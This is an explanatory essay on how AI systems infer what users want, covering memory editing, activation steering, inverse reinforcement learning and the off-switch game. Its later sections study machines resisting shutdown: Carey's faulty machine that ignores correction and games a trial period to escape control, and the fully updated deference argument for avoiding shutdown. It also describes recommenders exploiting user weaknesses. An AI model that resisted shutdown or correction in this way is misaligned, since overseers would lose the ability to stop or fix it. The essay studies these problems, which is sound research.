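Gumbo has a Memory page where users can read, edit, delete and add propositions. The woman with the takeaway habit could replace "User enjoys takeaway on Fridays" with "User is trying to stop ordering takeaway". Like a written request to a feed, her edit is more precise than pressing a button, and she can check that the system has registered it.

It is less clear what happens if she orders takeaway the following Friday. The GUM will write a new proposition and compare it with the one she edited. The revision step might produce "User is trying to stop but sometimes gives in", which would be right, or "User has gone back to ordering takeaway", which would undo her correction. Shaikh and colleagues describe no exception for propositions that a user wrote. If she deletes a proposition, the same evidence could lead the model to write it again. If she comments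 on a suggestion instead, Gumbo passes her comment to the GUM as another observation, which the GUM weighs as it would a screenshot.

In the evaluations, participants judged propositions and suggestions, but nobody measured whether an edit changed what Gumbo did later. As with the cloned TikTok accounts, researchers could test this by giving an edited and an unedited copy of a GUM the same week of screenshots, including a lapse such as a takeaway order, and comparing the results.

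Shao and colleagues note that memory alone does not change how Coco decides when to step in, so a user might have to correct that separately. If Coco has learned to offer a menu at six o'clock, editing a proposition about food may not stop it. The user could at least read what Coco has learned in the version that stores it as written rules, but not in the one that stores it as numerical weights. Shao and colleagues point out that users never confirm the GUM's propositions, and recommend controls to inspect, correct or reset what an assistant has learned. Such controls matter more as personal agents gain the power to send messages or delete files.

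### Editing a chatbot's internal representation

A chatbot may also form an impression of its user without writing it down. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to read and change this impression in Llama 2 Chat, an open language model. As the model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is a woman.

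Chen and colleagues found the weights using conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of a conversation and trained the probe on the activations at that point. The best probe for each attribute was right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

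They then used probes to change the model's answers. While the model wrote each answer, they added *Nv* to the activations *x* in ten of its layers. Here *v* is the direction that a probe associates with, say, high socioeconomic status, and *N* sets the size of the change. Given pairs of answers written under opposite settings, GPT-4 matched them to the right settings in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After its activations were shifted towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

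Nineteen people tried a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let them "pin" one to a different value. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. One man was getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system had classified him as a woman. He could correct this with a click. But when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers with her gender pinned to male, which reduced her trust in the chatbot.

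Unlike the Gumbo study, this provides direct evidence that an edit can change behaviour. Later work raises doubts about what the edit changes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without the model's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The simulated users had been told to reveal their attributes, so the probes may only have picked up what was obvious from the text. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user.

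The interventions are better evidence because they changed the answers, but they might work by introducing a topic into the text rather than by changing what the model assumes about the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that when they made a similar intervention strong enough, the answers consisted only of the group's name.

The main experiment tested whether a chatbot retains what users say about themselves. Simulated users stated their gender, race, age or socioeconomic status, then asked about foods, hobbies or other topics that people associate with a different group. In Gemma 2, for several groups, the probe indicated the stereotyped group more often than the one the user had stated. In Llama 3.1, it indicated the wrong gender up to 39% of the time. The probes were trained only on users' introductions, so they could not have learned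 to link hobbies with gender from their training data. Asking the chatbot directly would not have exposed the problem, because it seldom named the stereotyped group in reply.

Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely restore the identity a user had stated by pushing the models' activations towards it. But when the user had stated nothing and the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information", the models often mentioned the stereotyped group even more. A user could therefore use this method to replace a wrong assumption with a right one, but could not reliably remove one.

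A person's age or gender is weak evidence of what she wants from a conversation. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) examines what models assume users are seeking. When people asked for advice about personal conflicts, the models often assumed that they wanted validation. Changing such assumptions with probes reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But pushing a model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made it more sycophantic, the reverse of what the researchers expected. A control labeled "objectivity" that worked this way would have misled anyone who used it.

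These interventions change the model's activations only while it generates an answer. Once they stop, the model goes back to whatever it infers from the conversation. A product could store a user's pins and apply them every time, but the pins could then go out of date, like the notes that chat assistants keep from earlier conversations.

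## Inferring goals from choices: why the same behaviour fits opposite wishes

More data would fix many, but not all, of the mistakes that feeds and assistants make about their users, because even a complete record of a person's behaviour fits several accounts of what she wants, including opposite ones. Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard method of inferring goals from choices, shows this most clearly.

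### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine learns behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For each of many candidate reward functions, it works out how a person with those goals would act, and it favours the candidates that make the observed actions likely.

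The main alternative to inferring a person's goal is to copy their behaviour. A delivery robot that has copied a courier's turns gets stuck when a street closes, but one that has inferred that the courier wants to arrive quickly can plan another route. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) find inferring a reward function appealing because it can carry over to situations where nobody has seen the person act.

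An inferred goal carries over to new situations only if it is the right one. Suppose a courier always takes the river road, which is both the fastest route and the prettiest. A thousand identical trips won't show which of these matters to him. If roadworks slow the river road down and he switches to the motorway, speed is the better explanation. Earlier work that Villin and colleagues build on found that watching someone in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Villin and colleagues' algorithm selects which environments to watch, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

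These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. Villin and colleagues model an expert who chooses well, apart from a known amount of randomness. A real courier who stays on the river road throughout the roadworks might love the view or be driving out of habit.

### One policy, many reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) examine what happens without that knowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the *planner* *p* represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

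*p*(*R*) = π

The observer in their analysis knows π perfectly and can therefore predict everything she will do. This is still not enough to recover *R*, because for any reward function at all, some planner produces the same behaviour. Three explanations fit everyone:

- She is fully rational and wants exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to whichever action she takes in each situation and 0 to the others, and the planner picks the highest score.
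- She is fully anti-rational and always does what she least wants. The reward function gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to the others, and the planner picks the lowest score.
- She is indifferent. The reward function gives 0 to everything, and the planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.

A machine that accepted the first explanation would help her do more of what she already does. If it accepted the second, it would obstruct everything she does, and if it accepted the third, it would have no reason to do anything. Whatever the machine does, some reward function fits her behaviour and implies that she loses at least half as much as she possibly could.

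Nobody believes the second explanation of a real person, but it is hard to find a general principle that excludes it. The usual candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are among the simplest available, and Occam's razor doesn't exclude the second.

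A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, an effect called anchoring. The program would have to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which of a person's other quirks are mistakes and which are tastes.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. Critics reply that the realistic explanation might be the simplest, since a real person's goals and habits did produce the behaviour. Even then, simplicity could not distinguish it from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. Every explanation therefore has an opposite of about the same length.

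### Cake on three evenings in four

Suppose that someone eats cake on three evenings in four. With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes:

odds of cake = exp(β × *D*)

Here *D* is how much more she values an evening with cake than one without, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. The odds are 3 to 1, so β × *D* equals ln 3, or about 1.10. Watching her for another year would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate β from *D*.

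| Explanation | β | *D* | Evenings with cake | Help it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and usually chooses what she prefers | 1 | 1.10 | 75% | Keep cake in the house |
| She loves cake but chooses erratically | 0.1 | 11 | 75% | Go to some trouble so that she never misses it |
| She would rather not eat cake but tends to choose against her own wishes | −1 | −1.10 | 75% | Stop buying cake |

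Under both of the first two explanations, she is better off with cake, but by different amounts. The difference matters only when an assistant has to weigh cake against something whose value it knows independently. If a trip to the bakery has a value of −5 on the same scale, the trip is worthwhile under the second explanation but not under the first.

The third explanation leads to the opposite advice. It is also more believable than the claim that someone is anti-rational about everything, because it requires β to be negative only for sweet things in the evening. The user who keeps ordering the takeaway she wants to give up is a similar case.

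The formula rules out indifference, since a β or *D* of zero would mean she eats cake on only half of the evenings. Her behaviour alone doesn't rule it out, because a person who eats cake three evenings in four out of habit, whatever she wants, would fit the record just as well. An assistant could keep several explanations open and let her overrule it, which is the idea behind the off-switch game.

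### How people read each other

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection, but reply that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Few programmers would think to write down an assumption like the one in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing.

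Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that the same choice can fit opposite goals. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he probably will.

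Knowing whether Alice's estimate came from the cards or from Bob's manner would settle the question. An observer could look inside her brain to find out, but would first have to know what its activity represents. Most people would instead watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, which works because they already assume a lot about how people pursue money and romance.

The objection and the theorem are therefore compatible. The remaining dispute is over how much a designer has to build in. The theorem is a minor obstacle if a few common-sense assumptions are enough, and a larger one if many are needed or if people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

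The result matters less for a system that only has to predict people, because any row of the cake table will do for that. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what they want and satisfy it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

The most common assumption is that people choose roughly in line with their wishes. This makes β positive and removes the third row of the table, but it also leads an observer to mistake systematic errors for wishes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed he was nearly rational might conclude that he likes losing sleep over deadlines he then misses.

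Another approach is to learn how a person decides from tasks in which the goal is already known. If the cake eater reliably picks £10 over £5, her β for money is positive. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people with various biases who moved around a small grid. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned imprecisely, which hurt performance far more than learning the biases helped. Better networks might change that. A harder problem is that the method relies on people deciding in the same way across similar tasks, and a person may choose more sensibly with money than with cake.

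A bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell her preference from her move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

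Some mistakes also disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to achieve them. It proves that an algorithm can recover the goals to a guaranteed standard when the learner improves in certain ways, and shows that no such guarantee is possible for others. The approach suits a newcomer who tries the bad bakeries before finding the good one, but not someone who has had the same habit for ten years.

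### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider biases that do not fade. In *From Observation to Intervention*, they model a user who repeatedly chooses among options, such as restaurants, without knowing how often each serves a good meal. She favours the places that have seemed best so far but sometimes tries others. An observer sees where she goes but not whether the meals are good.

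In the first version of the model, she misjudges meals in a fixed way. She recognises a good meal with probability *u* and mistakes a bad one for a good one with probability *v*. If a proportion μ of a restaurant's meals are good, the proportion that seem good to her is:

ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

One of the simulations sets *u* to 0.3 and *v* to 0.8, so she usually mistakes good meals for bad ones and bad meals for good ones. At a restaurant where 90% of the meals are good, 35% seem good to her, and at one where 10% are good, 75% seem good, so she comes to favour the worse restaurant. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of a user with accurate judgement in a town where the two restaurants serve good meals 35% and 75% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer who sees only the choices can tell these users apart, however long the record. In their simulations,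 classifiers given 500 choices were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

In the second version, the user may have confirmation bias. Once a biased user is confident that a restaurant is good, she tends to experience even its bad meals as good. An observer can detect this by making the restaurant fail every time she goes, since an unbiased user soon gives up on it while a biased one keeps going back. In the simulations, the observer could identify the biased user with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if it also dictated where she ate, and after 27 if it waited for her to choose the restaurant herself. But waiting put unbiased users through about 10 failures instead of 16.

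This intervention does not work for every bias. If *v* is zero, a user with a fixed bias recognises every failure, just as an unbiased user does, so an observer learns nothing from the failures. If *v* is above zero, the observer learns something, but the paper does not guarantee how much. It also does not settle whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

To run this test, the takeaway assistant would have to spoil its user's dinner more than a dozen times. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that users have consented to, with evidence the users can check. Their own users were simulated, so we don't yet know whether people behave like the model. Even a successful test would show only that a user discounts bad meals, not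 whether they want to eat at home.

An assistant could try a gentler intervention with the cake eater by asking her on Sunday to choose her desserts for the week. If she orders no cake in advance but still eats it whenever there is some in the house, the third explanation becomes more plausible. But this inference relies on treating her choice on Sunday as a better guide to her wishes than her choice on Wednesday evening. That is another normative assumption, though many people would agree with it.

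### The risk of knowing someone's weaknesses

A system that separates people's goals from their mistakes has to learn about the mistakes, and it could then exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong explored this risk with a simulated video recommender. Each user had five numbers for tastes, such as genre, and five for susceptibility to tricks, such as cliffhangers. Every day the recommender picked one of 1,000 videos. The probability that the user watched it to the end was:

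P(watch) = exp(−Δ<sub>taste</sub>² − Δ<sub>trick</sub>²)

Each Δ is the distance between the user's numbers and the video's, so a close match on either set made her more likely to keep watching. But she benefited only from a match with her tastes. A video was worth 10 − 100Δ<sub>taste</sub>² to her, where zero is the value of doing something else.

A recommender that knew everything about its users and maximised viewing got them to finish about 77% of the videos, and the average value to them was −2.4. When another recommender picked the video each user would like best, users finished only 46%, but the average value to them was about +3.

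Gorman and Armstrong also compared two recommenders that maximised viewing, one that initially knew only users' tastes and another that initially knew only their weaknesses. Both were equally good at getting videos watched, so a company that checked only viewing figures would have seen no difference. But the one that knew users' weaknesses harmed users more at first. As each recommender learned the missing information from what people watched, both moved towards −2.4.

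Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system should learn people's values directly, because learning their biases first and then deducing their values from behaviour is more dangerous. This conclusion follows partly from the model's assumption that users gain nothing from the tricks. The recommender's knowledge of users' tastes also protected them only until the recommender discovered their weaknesses, while the choice of what it should maximise made a more lasting difference.

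### Asking people what they want

The most direct way to learn someone's values is to ask, but people can be wrong about their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people who regularly handle email at work 15 pairs of imaginary emails each and asked which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

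Effort was the best predictor of their choices, with a correlation of about 0.6 with how strongly people preferred AI help for an email. Urgency had a correlation of about zero. But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average, just ahead of effort. Lai and colleagues then used three sets of weights to predict the choices:

| Source of the weights | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Correct predictions |
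|---|---|---|---|
| What participants said mattered | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What participants chose | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

The differences are small, and the last rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same set of comparisons. A correlation of zero could also hide a more complicated pattern. Participants seemed keener on AI help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, but this interaction was not statistically significant. The emails were also imaginary, so even the "behaviour" in this study was answers to questions.

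Lai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch: urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it". When participants explained individual choices as they made them, about 20% of their reasons mentioned urgency. In the survey at the end, 66% of participants mentioned it.

One proposal is that assistants learn when to offer help from what users accept and reject, rather than from a settings page. This is sensible if the aim is to predict which offers people will accept. But it assumes that their choices show what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann question. Someone who always hands difficult emails to an AI may be glad to be rid of them, or may wish she were getting better at writing them herself.

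The participants' mistake was also specific. They were wrong about which features of an email influenced their choices, and a person can be wrong about that and still be right about her goals. The takeaway user may not know whether she orders on Fridays because she is tired or bored, but that is no reason to doubt her when she says she wants to stop.

Lai and colleagues also propose showing users the patterns in their own behaviour. An assistant could tell someone that she usually asks for help with long replies, whether or not they are urgent. She could then say whether she wants that to continue.

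## The off-switch game: when a machine that learns preferences lets itself be stopped

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants could ask her before it acts. Whether it has a reason to ask, and to stop if she says no, depends on its goal. If the goal is fixed, such as delivering a curry by seven o'clock, a user who tries to cancel the order is only an obstacle. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. Even without a survival instinct, such a machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can achieve almost any goal better while it is running.

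*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines whether a different kind of goal would change this. It uses a simple *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. The machine tries to get the human what she wants, but has to work out what that is.

### Act, switch off or ask

The machine has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the human. It does not know *U*, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. It moves first and has three options:

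- It can act immediately, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

For the takeaway assistant, the action might be ordering a curry on Friday. It can place the order, do nothing that evening, or ask.

If the machine decides alone, it has to rely on E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It acts if this average is positive and switches off if it is negative, so the expected value of deciding alone is max(E[*U*], 0).

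Now suppose that it asks, and that the human is rational in the sense that she allows an action exactly when it is good for her. If *U* is positive, she lets the machine go ahead and the result is *U*. If *U* is negative, she stops it and the result is 0. The result is therefore max(*U*, 0) in every case, and its average is E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from deferring to her is:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

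This gain is never negative. Since max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. The gain is zero only if the machine already knows whether the action is good or bad. Otherwise, her decision gives it useful information.

Suppose the curry is worth +10 to the user with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. At *p* = 0.6, ordering it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she cancels the order whenever it would be bad for her. At *p* = 0.99, ordering is worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so the machine still asks, but gains only 0.1 by doing so.

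The argument works only if her decision depends on *U*. If lightning sometimes hit the off switch, the machine would learn nothing about the curry by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that models the human as a random event like this never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of its other two options.

### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes cancel things they would have enjoyed and approve things they will regret. Suppose that the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not the curry is good for her. Asking is then worth:

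10*p*(1 − ε) − 10(1 − *p*)ε = 10(*p* − ε)

The first term covers the good curries that she approves, and the second the bad ones that she approves by mistake. Ordering without asking is still worth 10(2*p* − 1). With ε at 0.1, the numbers become:

| Probability that the curry is good (*p*) | Order without asking | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
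| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 0.99, the machine now does better by ordering without asking. For any *p* of at least one half, asking is better only if *p* − ε > 2*p* − 1, which simplifies to:

*p* < 1 − ε

The right-hand side is how often the user is right. The machine therefore defers only while it trusts its own model less than it trusts her. (If *p* is below one half, the alternative to asking is to do nothing, and asking is better only if *p* is above ε.)

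Sometimes a machine should trust itself more than the person who could switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by defining the problem relative to circumstances, so a machine might have to obey a shutdown request in some circumstances but not in others.

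People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a version of the Boltzmann formula. If the machine's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the human's choices track what is good for her. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if her corrections were random. If the human is perfectly rational and μ is 2, the gain is about 3.1 when σ is 10, but less than 0.01 when σ is 1.

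If π′ is negative on average, the machine never benefits from deferring. This would be true of the cake eater if she tends to choose against her own wishes. An assistant that modelled her as doing this in the evenings would have no reason to consult her then, although it might still consult her on a Sunday morning. Whether it defers depends on its estimate of her reliability, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn how reliable she is from her behaviour without further assumptions.

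A designer can't solve the problem by making the machine uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer building a machine for customers whose tastes are unknown. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine has the wrong reward function

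The machine works out all of these quantities from its own beliefs, so an error in those beliefs can remove its reason to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a series of examples. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.)

In Carey's first example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than all the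 other cases can add to it.

An off switch does not help, because the faulty machine assigns shutdown a value of 0 and expects a value of at least 2 from carrying on. It assigns no probability to a negative *U*, so it has nothing to learn from the human. Its model of her also includes occasional mistakes, which is enough for it to ignore her.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Force the machine to obey.** If a shutdown command always works, the human can ask for the safe action and switch the machine off if it does something else. The average result is 0.9. But if the machine can find a route on which it never receives the command, a faulty machine takes it.
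- **Reward shutdown.** A large enough reward makes the faulty machine shut down, but it makes the correct one shut down too, so neither does anything useful.
- **Make the machine indifferent.** The reward for shutting down equals whatever the machine would otherwise have expected to earn. This works if avoiding the switch costs the machine a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the machine can reuse the switch's parts.

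A fourth repair is to test how well the machine predicts the human. The machine obeys her for a trial period, then acts on its own model only if that model predicted her instructions accurately. Carey describes a machine that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. The human repeatedly asks for the good action. Because the machine represents both actions as the same thing, it predicts her requests perfectly. Passing the test this way frees it from her control, and it performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the machine never shuts down.

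Carey argues that an off switch is for situations where something else has already gone wrong, without claiming that such errors are common. The switch should therefore depend on as little of the machine as possible, ideally on one small module whose code people can verify. The rest of the machine would still need to have no incentive to remove or bypass that module.

### More rounds, costly questions and private information

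Deference can fail even when the machine has no faults. The original game assumes a single round, a rational human, and no penalty for asking her. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes each of these assumptions in turn.

Suppose the game lasts for 100 rounds and the machine has two actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single round, shutting down would be the best response. With 99 rounds left, the machine does better by doing nothing for now and proposing the other action next time, so it disobeys. The post's remedy is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If she can ask the machine to wait whenever she might want something else, the machine can infer from a shutdown request that nothing else is worth proposing.

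A longer game also involves longer plans, which people are more likely to misjudge. The machine could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would take too much of the user's time to be worth keeping, even if it rarely did anything unwanted. If each question in the curry example lowers the user's payoff by *c*, the machine asks only while *p* < 1 − ε − *c*/10. With ε at 0.1, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8.

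The post points out that its disobedient machines mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. It suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. One commenter doubts that approving small steps is safe, since a person who approved each bit a machine sent over the internet would not know what the whole message did. The commenter also argues that human irrationality is mostly manageable if the machine knows exactly what form it takes, and that the serious problem is a wrong model of how people's actions relate to their values.

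A perfectly rational human can still lack information. Suppose the assistant has read a message saying that six friends are coming for dinner, and the user hasn't seen it yet. If she cancels the curry, her decision is reasonable given what she knows, but it is a poor guide to what she would want if she had read the message. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the human and the machine have different information, the best strategy for a machine helping a rational human sometimes involves avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate never worsens the best result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

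*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives conditions under which an assistance-game machine shuts down when it should. The conditions include that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows everything the human has observed. A phone assistant might nearly meet the second condition, but few users would meet the first.

### Fully updated deference

The machine in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it does not. A more basic objection is that the machine could learn what she knows and then stop deferring. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has defended.

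In the article's example, a machine thinks that one of three goals is right and gives each a probability of one third. It starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that the first goal was wrong and that either of the others could be right. The machine would achieve 100 points by pursuing the right goal, but only 50 by splitting its effort between the other two. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 60. Shutting down then seems best, even though the humans are less capable.

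But the machine could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for the full 100 points. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a machine with other sources of information about what the human wants might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide.

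One possible response is to make the machine believe that it can't learn the right goal by observation. The Arbital article argues that this defeats the purpose, because the machine defers only if it believes that human choices reveal the right goal, and in that case it could learn the goal by watching those choices. A machine that expects to learn nothing more would average over the goals it still considered possible and pursue that average like any fixed goal.

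Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that it can't be sure of the colour unless it lets them switch it off and decide for themselves. It asks them for the colour instead, and once they say red, it has no further reason to let them switch it off. The machine cares which colour they prefer, but not about their main objection, which is to filling the universe with paperclips at all.

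Max Harms, an alignment researcher, imagines a machine that uses tiny devices in a person's brain to read his innermost desires and then arranges the world to satisfy them. If it is confident that it knows better than he does, it won't stop when he tells it to, because shutting down is a poor way of satisfying those desires. Harms raised the case with someone who had described a corrigible machine as one that does what its user wants. He asked whether such a machine should also act on a wish it found in a diary, and if so, where it should draw the line between listening to people and guessing what they want.

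In the formula, this machine has a *p* close to 1, so it defers only to someone who is almost never wrong. If it is right about what the person wants, he may be delighted with the outcome, but he still can't stop it. The same would be true of a takeaway assistant that was certain, correctly, that its user wanted to save money. It might refuse to order the curry she asked for, and she couldn't overrule it, even if she was grateful the next day.

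### Russell's replies

Russell replied to the argument in the same Astral Codex Ten article, and Yudkowsky responded. Russell's main objection was that the paperclip machine starts out certain that people want paperclips. He argued that a sensible designer would make the machine broadly uncertain at the start and never give the true goal a probability of zero. The machine would then act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning.

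The formula supports him if the human is rational, because deferring then brings a gain as long as the machine gives some probability to both a positive and a negative *U*. If the human is fallible, the machine has to give more than a token probability to being wrong. In the curry example, a machine with a *p* of 0.99 has not ruled out being wrong, but it still overrides a user who is wrong 10% of the time.

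If the 0.99 is justified, she is better off on average when the machine orders the curry without asking (9.8 against 8.9). But if the curry is good for her in only 30% of the cases where the machine is 99% confident, ordering it is worth −4 on average, while asking her first is worth 2.

A machine with broad uncertainty about a person's goals can still make this kind of error if it is wrong about how those goals lead to choices. Suppose the takeaway assistant starts with equal probabilities that its user wants takeaway on Fridays and that she wants to stop. It also assumes that she follows her wishes on 60% of Fridays. Each order then multiplies the odds that she wants takeaway by 1.5, and each skipped Friday divides them by 1.5. After 50 orders and 2 skipped Fridays, the odds are 1.5<sup>48</sup>, or about 280 million to one. If she cancels the next order, and the assistant treats that as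 one more skipped Friday, the odds fall to about 190 million to one. She does want to stop, and the assistant never ruled that out, but its assumption about her choices makes it almost impossible for it to reach that conclusion.

It would do better if it were also uncertain about that assumption. If it allowed that she might order out of habit, regardless of what she wants, more orders might do little to reduce its uncertainty. It would then have a reason to ask her, if it treated her answer as better evidence than her orders. Russell's advice is more promising if it covers people's errors as well as their goals, but the designer still has to assume correctly which evidence to trust.

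Russell also argued that a small error in the final goal would be tolerable. People who got 99.9% of the benefit of a machine with the right goal would probably still be far better off than with no machine. Yudkowsky disagrees about how small the error would be. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to produce a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. The off-switch game and the paperclip example can't settle this disagreement, because each assumes how large the error would be.

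Russell's final point was that "avoid shutdown and keep observing" is an action the machine could propose. Nobody needs to object if observing is certain to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, a machine that is unsure what people will say has a reason to ask them. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain, and that a machine that can foresee that point will protect itself until then.

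By this stage, the two were partly arguing about different aims. People would never need to stop a machine with a perfect learning rule, but Yudkowsky argues that they still could not stop it or correct the rule. MIRI researchers see this as a general problem with learning preferences. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that works out what it will eventually learn and then ignores the "frantically waving humans" who want to fix a mistake in the learning process.

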